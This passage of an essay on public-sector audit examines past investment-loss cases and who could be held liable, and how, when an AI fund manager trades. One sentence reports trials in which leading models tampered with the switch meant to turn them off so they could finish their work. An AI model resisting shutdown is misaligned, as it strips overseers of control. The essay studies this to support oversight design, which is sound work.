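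In July 2014 the tribunal's rapporteur, José Jorge, put the loss at 792.3 million dollars, according to Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian news site. This total combined separate amounts for separate decisions. The largest, 580.4 million, was for the purchase itself, and the tribunal assigned it to the executive directors who had approved the deal. The auditors calculated this amount using a consultancy's valuation of the refinery in its condition at the time. This method is fairer than comparing the price with what the refinery was worth years later, because the directors could have known the valuation when they made the decision. The result still depends heavily on whether the consultancy was right and on how much a buyer may reasonably pay for improvements it plans to make.

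Dividing up the loss also let the tribunal (TCU) correct one part without abandoning the rest. It later dropped a charge that Petrobras had failed to collect money from Astra for tax and labour liabilities.

The tribunal found it harder to decide who was responsible. It cleared the board in 2014. In February 2015 it held 14 people responsible and froze the assets of ten, but its members voted five to three not to freeze those of Graça Foster, a former head of Petrobras (Congresso em Foco's *TCU rejeita bloqueio de bens de Graça Foster*). A later report by the tribunal's analysts and the prosecutors attached to it again found no irregular management by the board, contradicting plea-bargain testimony that Rousseff had approved the deal knowing all its problems (Congresso em Foco's *Técnicos do TCU isentam conselho da Petrobras presidido por Dilma*).

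In October 2017 the tribunal nevertheless froze Rousseff's assets for a year, along with those of five others, including former finance minister Antonio Palocci and José Sérgio Gabrielli, who ran Petrobras at the time of the purchase. Such a freeze protects money the tribunal may later award and is not a finding of liability. Rousseff replied that there was no evidence that the board members who approved the deal had committed any crime, as PYMNTS's *Brazil court freezes ex leader Rousseff's assets over Petrobas deal* reports.

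In remarks quoted in Congresso em Foco's *TCU determina bloqueio de bens de Dilma por compra de Pasadena*, the new rapporteur, Vital do Rêgo, said the documents pointed to deliberate mismanagement, meant to hide the diversion of money. He conceded that the facts might at first suggest poor management, or decisions based on reasonable scenarios that did not come true.

It is right to distinguish a manager who knowingly overpays to conceal theft from one who is unlucky, but doing so requires evidence of what each person knew. A board that approves a purchase based on a misleading summary has a different defence from the executive who wrote it, even though the company loses the same amount.

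Two months earlier, the tribunal had ordered Gabrielli and Nestor Cerveró, a former director of Petrobras's international division, to pay 79.89 million dollars together. It also fined them 10 million reais each and barred them from public posts. In June 2025, 19 years after the first purchase, Supreme Court justice Kassio Nunes Marques cancelled Gabrielli's penalties, though he noted that documents showed Gabrielli had taken part in the negotiations (Ground News' *Nunes Marques Cancels the Condemnation of the TCU Against Former President*).

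The main case, over the 580.4 million dollars, was still on the tribunal's agenda in April 2021, according to a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown (2021). The bulletin listed Gabrielli, Cerveró and Palocci, among others, as responsible. The tribunal took more than a decade to decide who should pay for this purchase, although it can halt a tender within days.

### Britain's gold sales

The National Audit Office had a simpler task when it examined the sale of British gold, because it could neither punish anyone nor question the policy. In May 1999 the Treasury announced that it would sell more than half of the country's 715 tonnes of gold, to reduce the risk of holding so much of the reserves in one asset. The Bank of England sold 395 tonnes at 17 auctions between July 1999 and March 2002. The sales raised about 3.5 billion dollars, roughly 275 dollars an ounce, and the Treasury put the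 money into interest-paying foreign-currency investments.

The audit office reported in January 2001, while the auctions were still going on. It examined how the Treasury and the Bank had organised the sales and was broadly satisfied.

In 2001, gold cost about 265 dollars an ounce, so the sales looked harmless. In October 2025 the price passed 4,000 dollars, which would have made the 395 tonnes worth about 51 billion dollars. Not all of the difference is a loss, because the investments that replaced the gold earned interest. But anyone who judged the sales by their result would have reached opposite verdicts in 2001 and 2025, even though what ministers knew in 1999 was the same.

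The limit on the British auditor therefore protected it from hindsight but also kept the most important question, whether to sell at all, out of its report. An auditor with a wider remit could have asked, without knowing any later price, whether the Treasury had properly analysed how much gold the country needed. Without that analysis, the decision would have been poorly prepared even if the gold price had then fallen for 20 years.

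The boundary is close to the one the Corte di Cassazione drew in 2021 between the terms of a derivative and the decision to use derivatives. Some questions could fall on either side. For example, the Treasury announced the sales in advance to make them open and fair, but the gold price fell before the first auction. An auditor could treat the announcement as part of the policy or as a method of selling.

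### What decided each case

| Case | Decision | Ruling or report | Outcome | What it turned on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian state derivatives: the bank | Closure agreed in 2011 | 2021 | Outside the court's jurisdiction | Whether the bank had replaced the Treasury's own judgment |
| Italian state derivatives: the officials | Closure agreed in 2011 | 2021 | Claim allowed to proceed | Whether the charge concerned the lawfulness of their conduct |
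| Basilicata's swaps | 2006 | 2022 | Officials cleared | Sound reasons, a market price and precautions at the time |
| Pasadena: the asset freeze | 2006 | 2017 | Assets frozen for a year | Signs of deliberate mismanagement |
| British gold sales | 1999 | 2001 | Broadly favourable report | How well the Treasury ran the auctions |

Neither court of accounts treated a loss as sufficient proof of fault. Hindsight probably had more influence on which decisions they examined than on how they judged them. If interest rates had risen after 2005, the Treasury would have made money on its swap with Morgan Stanley, and prosecutors would have had no loss to claim, however careless the officials had been about the closure clause. Those officials would have been like the 40 in the earlier example who chose badly and were lucky.

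Audit bodies can most easily judge a decision fairly against a clear rule, like those behind France's formal offences, because whether someone broke the rule does not depend on how the investment turns out. But rules cannot settle most investment decisions without leaving the fund little to decide.

For those decisions, the Basilicata ruling is the most useful model, although it depends on the records that officials keep. A fund could make the court's work easier by recording its reasons, the prices it compared and its estimated chance of success before each large investment. A single loss could not prove such an estimate wrong. But suppose a manager had given each of 100 independent investments a 60% chance of success and no more than 44 had succeeded. If the estimates were right, a result that poor would occur only about once in 1,000 times, so an auditor would have good grounds to ask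 how the manager had arrived at the 60% figure.

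## Who can be held liable when an AI system makes the investment

A court of accounts cannot fine an AI fund manager or make it repay a loss. INTOSAI's standard applies only to individuals, who pay with their own money, and an AI system has no salary, career or money of its own.

Suppose the imagined fund's mandate limits its holding in any one company to 10 billion euros. The AI fund manager mistakenly buys 1 billion euros of one company's shares every day for 20 trading days, and the price then halves. The fund loses 10 billion euros, half of it on the shares above the limit. Buying those shares clearly broke the mandate, but it is much harder to say who should be liable for the loss.

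### What a sanction does

A sanction can compensate the public body, deter misconduct, remove a person from a post, publish a fault and clarify a rule. INTOSAI's standard mentions most of these, including the effect of a judgment on an official's career and the preventive value of publicity. Compensation and deterrence work only if the wrongdoer has something to lose. The other functions mostly require someone who can change what happens next.

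| Function | Does it work on an AI fund manager? | Closest replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Compensate the loss | No | Payment by the supplier, an insurer or a bond |
| Deter misconduct | No, though it still works on the people around the system | Correcting the model's training |
| Remove the person | Yes | Withdrawing the model or narrowing its mandate |
| Publish the fault | Only through the people and companies responsible for it | A report that identifies the model version and who chose it |
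| Clarify the rule | Yes, if someone turns the ruling into instructions | A rewritten mandate and new tests |

Personal liability never provided much compensation for large losses, so the state gives up little compensation by using an AI system. It gives up more deterrence, because software doesn't fear legal action, and that fear explained most of the fall in corruption in the Brazilian lottery study.

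A developer can get a similar result by training the model on simulated markets and lowering its score whenever it breaks a limit, until it does so less often. But someone has to carry out this training. Brazilian mayors reacted to news of an audit in a neighbouring municipality, while a ruling about one model leaves rival models unchanged until their developers act. Once a developer has a correction, it can install it in every copy of the model.

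Removing a model is easier than removing an official, because the fund doesn't need to hold a disciplinary hearing. But a newer version from the same supplier may have the same flaw, particularly if the supplier trained it in the same way. A milder step is to narrow the model's mandate, for example by barring it from derivatives or having a separate program reject any order that would take a holding above the limit.

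Clarifying the rule may work better than it does with people. After the French ruling on the animal-welfare foundation, other charities had to read the judgment and remember it. A fund can put a ruling into the model's instructions and test whether the model follows it. If the model breaks the rule in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

After 300 tests without an error, an auditor can be about 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 1%. But for a fund that places 2.5 million orders a year, even a rate of 0.01% would mean 250 bad orders. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence takes about 30,000 tests without an error. An auditor could repeat the same kind of decision that many times with a model, which no court could do with an official. But the results apply to real trading only if the tests resemble real markets and the model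 behaves the same way when it is not being tested.

### Four possible defendants

If the system cannot pay, an auditor has to look at the people and organisations involved. The table compares them for the 5-billion-euro loss, assuming that the official who approved the system earns 100,000 euros a year and that the supplier charges 20 million. The last column applies the cap that Italy's Parliament set in January 2026.

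| Possible defendant | Control | Knowledge | Most an Italian court could award for gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board member | Can replace the model or restrict it, but does not approve orders | Summary reports | 400,000 euros, or 0.008% of the loss |
| Official who approved the system | Only before it starts | Test results and the supplier's documents | 200,000 euros, or 0.004% |
| Supplier | Training and updates, and perhaps daily operation | Knows the model best | 40 million euros, or 0.8%, if the court has jurisdiction and the cap applies |
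| The state | Writes the mandate and decides to use AI | Whatever the fund reports | Nothing useful, because the state would be paying itself |

A prosecutor would have to base the case against the board on its supervision, because no member made the purchase or saw it in advance. The holding was above the limit for the last ten trading days, so two weekly reports should have shown the breach. A board that received both and did nothing looks grossly negligent, provided a clear rule required it to act. Without such a rule, Italy's new definition of gross negligence might protect it. If the fund is a state-owned company, the French offence of seriously failing in required checks fits the board's inaction better.

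The official who approved the system had more control than the board, but only for a short time. If a model approved in 2027 failed in 2033, France's five-year deadline would have passed, unless the official had approved a later version. Italy's deadline runs from the harmful event, so an Italian official could face a claim over a decision made many years earlier. That risk would add to the fear of signing, since the official gains little personally from approving the system.

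The supplier can afford to pay far more than any individual, but a court of accounts may not have jurisdiction over it. The French system excludes companies. In Italy, the test from the Morgan Stanley case is whether the company has replaced the administration's judgment with its own. A company whose model chooses every investment seems much closer to meeting that test than a bank that gave advice. The supplier could argue that it sold a tool and the fund decided how to use it. That argument is convincing if the fund runs the model on its own computers and can change its settings, but much weaker if the supplier operates the model every day and updates it without asking the fund.

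In countries without a court of accounts, the fund would have to sue under its contract. Software suppliers often limit their liability, commonly to a multiple of the fee. A fund has the most power to refuse such a clause before it signs. South Africa's Auditor-General could add pressure by ordering the head of the fund to recover the money, much as in the water tanker case.

Suing the state achieves little when taxpayers bore the loss, because they would also fund the compensation. It makes sense only if the money belongs to a particular group, such as future pensioners, whom other taxpayers could reimburse. The French court normally cannot fine ministers, even though they may have made the most important choices, such as using an AI fund manager and letting it trade without approval.

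### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the general problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because that person can control it and predict its behaviour. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it follows, so at some point neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would then be unfair to hold either responsible. He argued that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot cover them.

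This argument overstates how much control responsibility requires. A board that hires a human fund manager can't predict every trade either, but it still has a duty to choose the manager carefully, set limits and check the results. In the example, someone only had to foresee that the model might exceed a limit, not which company's shares it would buy. Funds have limits because that risk is foreseeable.

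In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt treats AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, as a new case of an old problem, in which one party acts for another and knows more than the person it serves. Kolt warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail when an agent works very fast and its decisions are hard to interpret. The imagined fund's AI manager fits that description. The analogy with a human manager therefore supports a duty to supervise, but it does not show that a board of five can fulfil it.

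*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law, and that the law could impose duties on such agents without giving them the rights of a person. This would give an auditor a standard for judging the system's own conduct. A breach would then be a reason to withdraw or correct the model, but not a way to recover any money.

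A narrower gap remains when the model makes a mistake although nobody was careless. Suppose the supplier tested the model thoroughly, the official studied the results and the board acted on every warning, yet the model still bought 10 billion euros too much in shares in a single day. A court that requires fault could have found a human trader grossly negligent for the same order, but here it could not order anyone to pay.

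This objection is stronger against blaming someone than against making them pay. French accountants used to owe the state for missing money even if they had been careful, and employers in many countries must compensate for harm their employees cause. Such rules decide in advance that whoever is best placed to prevent a loss or insure against it will pay for it, without implying that this person did anything wrong.

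### A person kept to take the blame

An organisation can also hide the gap by attributing the software's decisions to a person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that title. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the technology. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot switched off and left the pilots in a confusing situation.

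A fund could easily create such a post by requiring the board to approve every order. At 10,000 orders a day and one minute per order, each of the five members would need about 33 hours a day. At ten seconds per order, each would spend about five and a half hours a day on approvals. Every purchase would have a human signature, but ten seconds is too short to find out whether an investment is sensible.

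A better test of blame is what the person could have done. A board member who can see large holdings every day, has an expert to question them and can stop the model can fairly be blamed if a breach goes on for two weeks. It would be unfair to blame a junior official who gets 10,000 approval requests a day, whatever that official's formal duties are.

The opposite danger is that people blame the software. The Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* reports a worry in the Western Balkans that political avatars could become convenient scapegoats, and quotes an observer's joke about unpopular decisions, "blame the bot". Both dangers can occur in the same organisation, for example if a minister blames the model in public while the fund's lawyers point to the junior official who approved the order.

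### How Italy, France and Albania assign responsibility

In Italy, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) lets public administrations use AI only to support their formal decisions. A person must still make the decision and is solely responsible for any measure or procedure in which the administration used AI. Administrations must also make sure that the people affected can find out how the system works and that its use is traceable.

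Applied strictly, this rule would forbid the imagined fund's arrangement rather than identify a defendant, because no person decides on individual orders. But the rule may not apply, since it concerns formal administrative measures and buying shares on an exchange is usually an ordinary commercial transaction. A fund set up as a company also might not count as a public administration.

The law also requires administrations to train their staff and organise the responsible use of AI within their existing staffing and budgets. This weakness supports Elish's argument, because an official could be solely responsible for a decision without getting any more time to check it.

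France restricts the software instead. In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), the Conseil constitutionnel ruled that an administration cannot use an algorithm that can revise its own rules as the only basis for a decision about an individual unless it controls and validates the changes. The administration must also be able to explain to that person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm. The sponsors of an amendment with that wording in the Assemblée nationale said it would prevent automatic decisions by algorithms that the administration no longer controlled and could not explain. They gave deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI models, as an example.

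This comes close to accepting Matthias's first option, giving up such machines, for at least one kind of decision. A model that stays fixed between approved updates would satisfy the rule on self-revision, though its owner might still struggle to explain its decisions. The French limits protect people who receive a decision, such as a student refused a university place, but taxpayers whose fund buys the wrong shares have no comparable right to an explanation.

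In Albania, Prime Minister Edi Rama answers for the AI system Diella. In September 2025 he presented Diella, a virtual assistant, as a "minister" that would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". According to the government's list of ministers, Rama is responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry. DW reports that the presidential decree did not name Diella as a member of the cabinet, and that Rama therefore controls an entity with no legal existence.

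Diella has also done less than the title "virtual minister" suggests. Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella* quotes Rama as saying, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" In Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister describes AI in public procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year. Rama has since announced a second procurement assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

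If people still make the decisions, the ordinary law applies to them and there is no gap in liability. The people behind the system may also need checking. According to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (2026), the state agency for the information society built Diella, Albania's AI minister, with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. A year after the launch, the agency was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations concern people, not Diella's output, but they show why an auditor who examines an AI fund manager should also examine whoever built it and can change its settings.

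### Making it easier to sue

Courts can narrow the responsibility gap by asking claimants to prove less. The European Commission proposed a directive on civil liability for AI in 2022 but announced its withdrawal in its work programme for 2025. Italy then drafted its own rules. Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), a draft decree of June 2026, would help anyone who claims damages for harm from an AI system:

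- If the claim is plausible, a judge can order the other side to hand over the system's logs, technical documentation, risk assessments and information on human oversight.
- If the other side refuses to produce these documents, the judge can treat the claimant's facts as admitted after weighing the other evidence.
- If the defendant broke a duty under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the court presumes that the breach caused the damage unless the defendant proves otherwise.
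- Complying with the AI Act does not by itself protect a defendant.

The claimant must still prove the breach and the defendant's fault. On 4 August 2026 the government gave final approval to two decrees adapting Italian law to the AI Act, according to NT+ Diritto's *Riforma 231, AI Act e riordino Corte conti*. The draft decree discussed here is probably one of them, though its final wording may differ.

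Access to documents would help the fund most, because it would apply to contract claims against the supplier. The presumption would help less, because many of the AI Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of those systems includes ones that judge whether a person is creditworthy, but not ones that manage an investment portfolio.

The draft also makes it a crime to fail to secure a high-risk AI system. According to the explanatory report, the crime targets the human omission, not the system. This provision answers Matthias directly because it places the fault in the design, training or use of the system, before the harm occurs. The crime requires a danger to life, public safety or national security, so a bad investment would hardly ever qualify. A company convicted under these provisions could lose the right to contract with public bodies, which is the nearest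 equivalent to removing an official from office.

The EU's new product liability directive covers software but would help even less, because it compensates natural persons for injury, damaged property or lost data, and the fund has suffered a purely financial loss. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The Italian government sent its draft to Parliament on 7 August (Camera dei deputati, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante attuazione della direttiva (UE) 2024/2853*, 2026).

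### A bond payable without proof of fault

A more direct remedy is to require the operator, the company that runs the AI system for the fund, to post a bond or buy insurance before starting work. The fund could then collect from either one without proving that anyone was careless.

The bond cannot cover every investment loss. Suppose the fund's yearly return follows a normal distribution with an average μ of 5% and a standard deviation σ of 10%. It would lose money in about 31% of years. If the bond refunded each year's loss, the average payment, as a share of the fund, would be

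σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ) ≈ 2.0%

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. For a fund of 1 trillion euros, that is about 20 billion euros a year, or two-fifths of the expected return. No supplier would accept this for a fee of 20 million.

The bond should therefore pay only for losses from a breach of a written rule, such as the limit on holdings. In the example, it would cover the 5 billion euros lost on the shares above the limit but not the other 5 billion. The parties would still argue about whether the model broke the rule and how much the breach cost, but they could settle most of that using logs and market prices, without having to establish what a board member knew six years earlier.

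Suppose the chance of such a breach is 0.5% a year and the loss is always 5 billion euros. An insurer that covered the whole loss would pay out 25 million a year on average, which is more than the supplier's fee. If it covered only the first 1 billion, it would pay out 5 million a year on average and charge more than that to cover its costs and profit. The fund would then recover 20% of the loss, compared with 0.04% from all five board members under the Italian cap.

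Insurance compensates the fund but weakens deterrence, since a loss costs the supplier little more than a higher premium next time. A cash bond of 1 billion euros keeps the deterrent but ties up capital. If the supplier's cost of raising the money is 2 percentage points higher than the interest it earns on the bond, the bond costs it 20 million euros a year, its entire fee. A more practical arrangement would combine the two, with the supplier putting up the first 100 million euros itself, at a cost of 2 million a year, and insuring the next 900 million. It would then risk losing the equivalent of five years' fees.

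The fund would probably bear these costs through a higher price, but besides cover it would get information about the model's risk, because insurers would have to estimate how often the model breaks its rules. If one supplier's premium were five times another's, the board would have a useful warning before it signed the contract.

The strongest objection is that many funds may use the same model. An insurer can usually rely on accidents happening at different times, but a flaw in a shared model could make 20 funds claim on the same day. If each had 1 billion euros of cover, the claims would total 20 billion. Insurers might refuse the business or limit their total payment, and only a few very large suppliers could post bonds instead. With less competition, a fund would find it harder to withdraw a bad model and switch to another supplier.

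Italy's draft decree includes only part of such a scheme. It lets an injured party claim directly against the insurer, as after a road accident, but does not require anyone to insure, according to NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale*. Under Italy's January reform, each of the five board members would need cover for a debt of at most 400,000 euros. The company whose model makes the investments would not need any cover, although the model can lose billions.

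A bond of this kind also does not cover foolish investments that break no rule. If the AI fund manager stayed within every limit but bought shares that no competent investor would buy, the fund would get nothing. Adding rules would extend the cover, but each one would also leave the model less freedom to make the good investments the government chose it to make.

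## An AI-managed fund under each kind of audit

A bond pays after the fund has lost money, but an auditor might prevent some of the loss, depending on how much of the work the software does and how quickly the auditor can act. No public fund appears to have given an AI system full control of its investments.

### How far public funds use AI

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, was worth about 2.07 trillion euros in August 2026, according to DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026). That is roughly twice as much as the imagined fund. Its managers said in March that AI systems would eventually make some investment decisions under human supervision, but that the tools still make too many errors to do so yet. Cyprus Mail's *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026) quotes the fund's head of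 AI, Stian Kirkeberg, as expecting a stage at which an agent makes some decisions "and we just monitor what it does".

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 28*, its plan for 2026 to 2028, reports 49 million transactions a year, 98% of them automated. That figure appears to describe how the fund processes transactions, not how it chooses investments. According to the manager's *Strategy 25 close-out report*, though, AI models predict changes in the share index that the fund follows and generate signals for investment decisions, and parts of its bond trading are fully automated.

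The same report records 1,419,552 settled trades in three years, or about 1,900 per trading day. The imagined fund places 10,000 orders a day, about five times as many, although one trade can take several orders.

AI's contribution to the results is harder to measure. Nicolai Tangen, the fund's chief executive, told Parliament in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) that the fund had cut its trading costs by 30% between 2023 and 2025, saving 4.8 billion kroner, and that AI was a significant part of the effort. The close-out report estimates the saving at 5.8 billion kroner and attributes part of it to better market conditions. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, which would be a good subject for an ordinary performance audit.

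A public fund can also come to depend on AI through the firms it hires. Outside managers run about 5% of the Norwegian fund under 111 mandates. Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart* reports a 2026 survey of 131 asset managers, 55% of which had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy.

An AI system called SKAI has a seat on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state fund, which owns large national companies. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a board member with voting rights. Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* (2025) reports that it can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters. SKAI first took part in a meeting on 17 October 2025, when the board discussed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year (Samruk-Kazyna, *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of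 Directors*, 2025).

SKAI is one of eight members listed in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, so it cannot decide anything alone. The government appointed it as an additional member "on a pilot basis", according to HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft listing document for the national railway company.

Even that may go further than the law allows. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, notes that Kazakh company law admits only natural persons as directors. People also have to upload SKAI's documents and may have to sign its absentee ballots, which could count as unlawful delegation. If all eight board members approved a ruinous deal, a court that can punish only individuals could pursue the seven human members but not SKAI.

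### Two audits of public AI systems

Auditors have more experience with AI in public administration than in public investment. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which despite its name can only report, found in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that only three of the nine met all its basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked their crime-prediction system for bias. Two other bodies had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing with the supplier on who was responsible for what.

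The Dutch auditors could recommend changes but could not order the police to switch the system off. They still identified a missing test and an unclear contract, faults that would matter in an investment fund, without having to show that anyone had broken the law or lost money.

The French Cour des comptes can punish, but its 2024 report on AI in the economy and finance ministry, *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques*, also ended in recommendations. One of the ministry's systems searches aerial photographs for swimming pools and buildings that owners have not declared for tax. The court could not suspend that system, and it could have fined an official only in a separate case, after prosecutors had proved one of the ten offences in French law. Brazil's tribunal has more options because it can suspend a tender for an AI system before the government buys it.

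In both audits, the public body received a list of things to fix. The difference between the two institutions would appear only if an official had committed an offence.

### The AI fund manager buys a forbidden asset

Suppose the fund's mandate bans shares in companies that make cluster munitions. The AI fund manager buys 400 million euros of shares in such a company because its list of banned companies is a month out of date.

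An audit office could trace the error to the list and check whether the fund had bought anything else it should not have. This would take months, and by then the fund would probably have sold the shares. The office's report would still be useful if it led the fund to update the list every day.

Of the three events, this one gives a prosecutor the clearest breach, because the purchase was forbidden whether the price rose or fell. But the prosecutor would have to attribute the purchase to a person, perhaps the official who let the list go out of date. A judgment would probably take a year or more. In Italy, the prosecutor could claim repayment only if the purchase had caused a loss.

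Prior approval could prevent the purchase if it applied to the fund's controls instead of its orders. The auditor would approve the list and a separate program that blocks any order for a company on it before the order reaches the exchange. But if the approved list had left the company out, the auditor would share the blame.

A suspension order would come too late to stop the purchase, which takes a fraction of a second, but it could stop the fund from buying more. The auditor would need a separate power to make the fund sell the shares it had already bought. Brazil's tribunal has something close to this, since it can set a deadline for a public body to correct an illegal act.

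### Lawful trades lose 8%

An 8% loss would cost the fund 80 billion euros, 200 times the value of the forbidden purchase, but it would not be surprising. In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, Tangen (2025) told Parliament that the Norwegian fund could fall by 35% or more if tariffs rose and trade weakened.

A report is the most useful response here, because it can separate losses caused by the market from losses caused by the manager. The Norwegian fund's mandate helps auditors do this. The finance ministry sets a benchmark, a standard portfolio of 70% shares and 30% bonds, and limits how far the fund's return may be expected to deviate from it. The limit on this deviation, called expected relative volatility, is 1.25 percentage points in normal market conditions, and the figure at the end of 2025 was 0.37.

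Suppose the imagined fund has the same limit and the same figure. If its benchmark fell by 7.7%, the fund did 0.3 points worse, an ordinary result. But if the benchmark fell by only 5%, the gap is 3 points, about eight times the expected deviation. The auditor should then ask whether the model took risks that the fund's own measure missed.

A British auditor could not question the instruction to hold 70% in shares, even if it had caused most of the loss.

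A court of accounts could do nothing about a loss without a breach, because such a loss is not an offence in France, a manifest breach in Italy or a material irregularity in South Africa. Prior approval would have no effect by this point either. At most, it could have made the legislature state in the mandate how large a loss it would accept.

A suspension order would probably do harm. The Norwegian fund lost 1.9% in the first quarter of 2026, but after a recovery in April it was up 4.2%, as Tangen told Parliament. An order to sell everything at the end of March would have made the loss permanent. An order that only banned new purchases would have done less damage, but it would have stopped the fund from buying when others have to sell, which is one of its main advantages.

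### A harmful run of orders is under way

In the third event, the AI fund manager starts buying and selling the same shares over and over at a loss. The fund is losing 1 billion euros an hour, and five hours of trading remain.

Something similar happened to the American broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Faulty trading software, not an AI system, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than 460 million dollars, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff made it worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly.

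A report could explain such a run only afterwards. A sanction would also come later, although the threat of one might encourage staff to watch the alarms. Limits approved in advance could take effect immediately, for example by blocking all orders once the fund's losses on shares bought and sold that day reached 500 million euros.

A suspension order could end the run if it arrived within minutes. In Brazil a single member of the tribunal could issue one, but would need help from someone who was watching the fund's trades and understood them.

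As in the student grants case, the order should go to whoever handles the money, here the brokers who carry out the trades and the custodian, the bank that holds the fund's shares. A broker can stop the trading by refusing to carry it out, whatever the AI system does, while relying on the system to stop itself would be risky. Institutional Investor describes an experiment with over 100,000 trials in which some of the leading models tampered with the switch meant to turn them off, so that they could complete their work. Under certain conditions the rate reached 97%. These trials were tests and did not involve real funds.

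| Event | Report | Personal sanction | Prior approval | Suspension order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden purchase of 400 million euros | Finds the outdated list, in months | A fine if a person was at fault, in a year or more | Blocks the order at once if the approved list is right | Prevents further purchases, within hours or days |
| Lawful loss of 80 billion euros | Separates the market's losses from the model's, in months | None without a legal breach | No effect after the event | Probably harmful |
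| Harmful run costing 1 billion euros an hour | Explains the cause, in months | Punishes people who ignored alarms, in years | Limits the loss at once through fixed rules | Ends the run if it arrives within minutes |

### What an auditor could approve in advance

Auditing each of the fund's 10,000 daily orders for half an hour would take 5,000 hours of work a day, or about 700 people working seven hours each. That is nearly two-thirds of the staff of Britain's National Audit Office. The checks would also delay every purchase while prices moved.

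Mandates, model versions and very large positions are few enough to check. Suppose that in one year the legislature changes the mandate once, the supplier releases six versions of the model, and 40 purchases would each take a holding above 5 billion euros. The auditor would examine 47 decisions instead of 2.5 million.

The mandate is the most important of these. According to the Norwegian Government's *Executive summary*, about 97% of the Norwegian fund's value comes from the money paid in and the return on the ministry's benchmark. This figure overstates the benchmark's effect because it includes the oil revenue that the state paid in, but the managers' own choices still account for only about 3% of the fund's value.

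An auditor can also cover a lot of money by examining only a few large positions. At the end of 2025, ten companies accounted for 21.3% of the Norwegian fund's shares. If the imagined fund held 700 billion euros of shares in the same proportions, ten holdings would be worth 149 billion euros. Kazakh law already uses size to determine who must approve a transaction. For example, only Samruk-Kazyna's board can approve the purchase or sale of 10% or more of another company's shares.

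A size threshold should apply to the total holding, since a model could otherwise avoid it by splitting a purchase into hundreds of small orders. The auditor would also have to answer quickly and keep the request secret. Anyone who learned that the fund was about to buy 5 billion euros of one company's shares could buy some first and sell them to the fund at a higher price.

Someone has to decide what counts as a new model version. Suppliers may change a model's training, its instructions or the data it receives, and a small change in any of these could alter its trades. The fund could run the old and new versions on the same 250 past trading days and ask for approval if more than, say, 1% of orders by value differed. The auditor would check that the fund had run the required tests and that the model had passed them, without having to judge whether it invested well.

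Italian law treats the court's silence as approval. For a new version of the fund's model, silence could safely count as refusal instead, because the fund can keep trading with the old version. Urgent repairs would need an exception, such as provisional approval for ten days.

### When to halt the trading

An auditor who sees a suspicious run of orders has to decide before knowing whether it is harmful. Let *q* be the chance that the harm is real, *L* the further loss that a halt would avoid, and *C* the cost of a needless halt, such as missed trades and the work of restarting the system. Halting pays on average if

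*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

or, after solving for *q*, if

*q* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

In the third event, *L* is 5 billion euros. If *C* is 300 million euros, halting has the lower expected cost once *q* exceeds 0.3 / 5.3, or about 5.7%, so above that threshold the auditor should stop the trading even if it is probably harmless.

*L* covers only future losses, so it shrinks during the day. The table assumes that *C* stays at 300 million euros because most of the cost comes from restarting the fund over the following days.

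| Trading time left | Loss a halt would avoid | Halt if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5 billion euros | 5.7% |
| 3 hours | 3 billion euros | 9.1% |
| 1 hour | 1 billion euros | 23% |
| 30 minutes | 500 million euros | 37.5% |

If an auditor waits four hours for better evidence, the fund loses 4 billion euros in that time, and the evidence then has to be much stronger.

The formula also explains why the auditor should not halt lawful trading after an 8% fall. The fund has already lost the 80 billion euros, and prices are about as likely to rise as to fall further, so *L* is close to zero.

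Following the rule would be uncomfortable, because most halts would turn out to be needless. Suppose harmful runs occur on one trading day in 1,000. An alarm detects 95% of them but also goes off on 1% of normal days. When it sounds, the chance of real harm is

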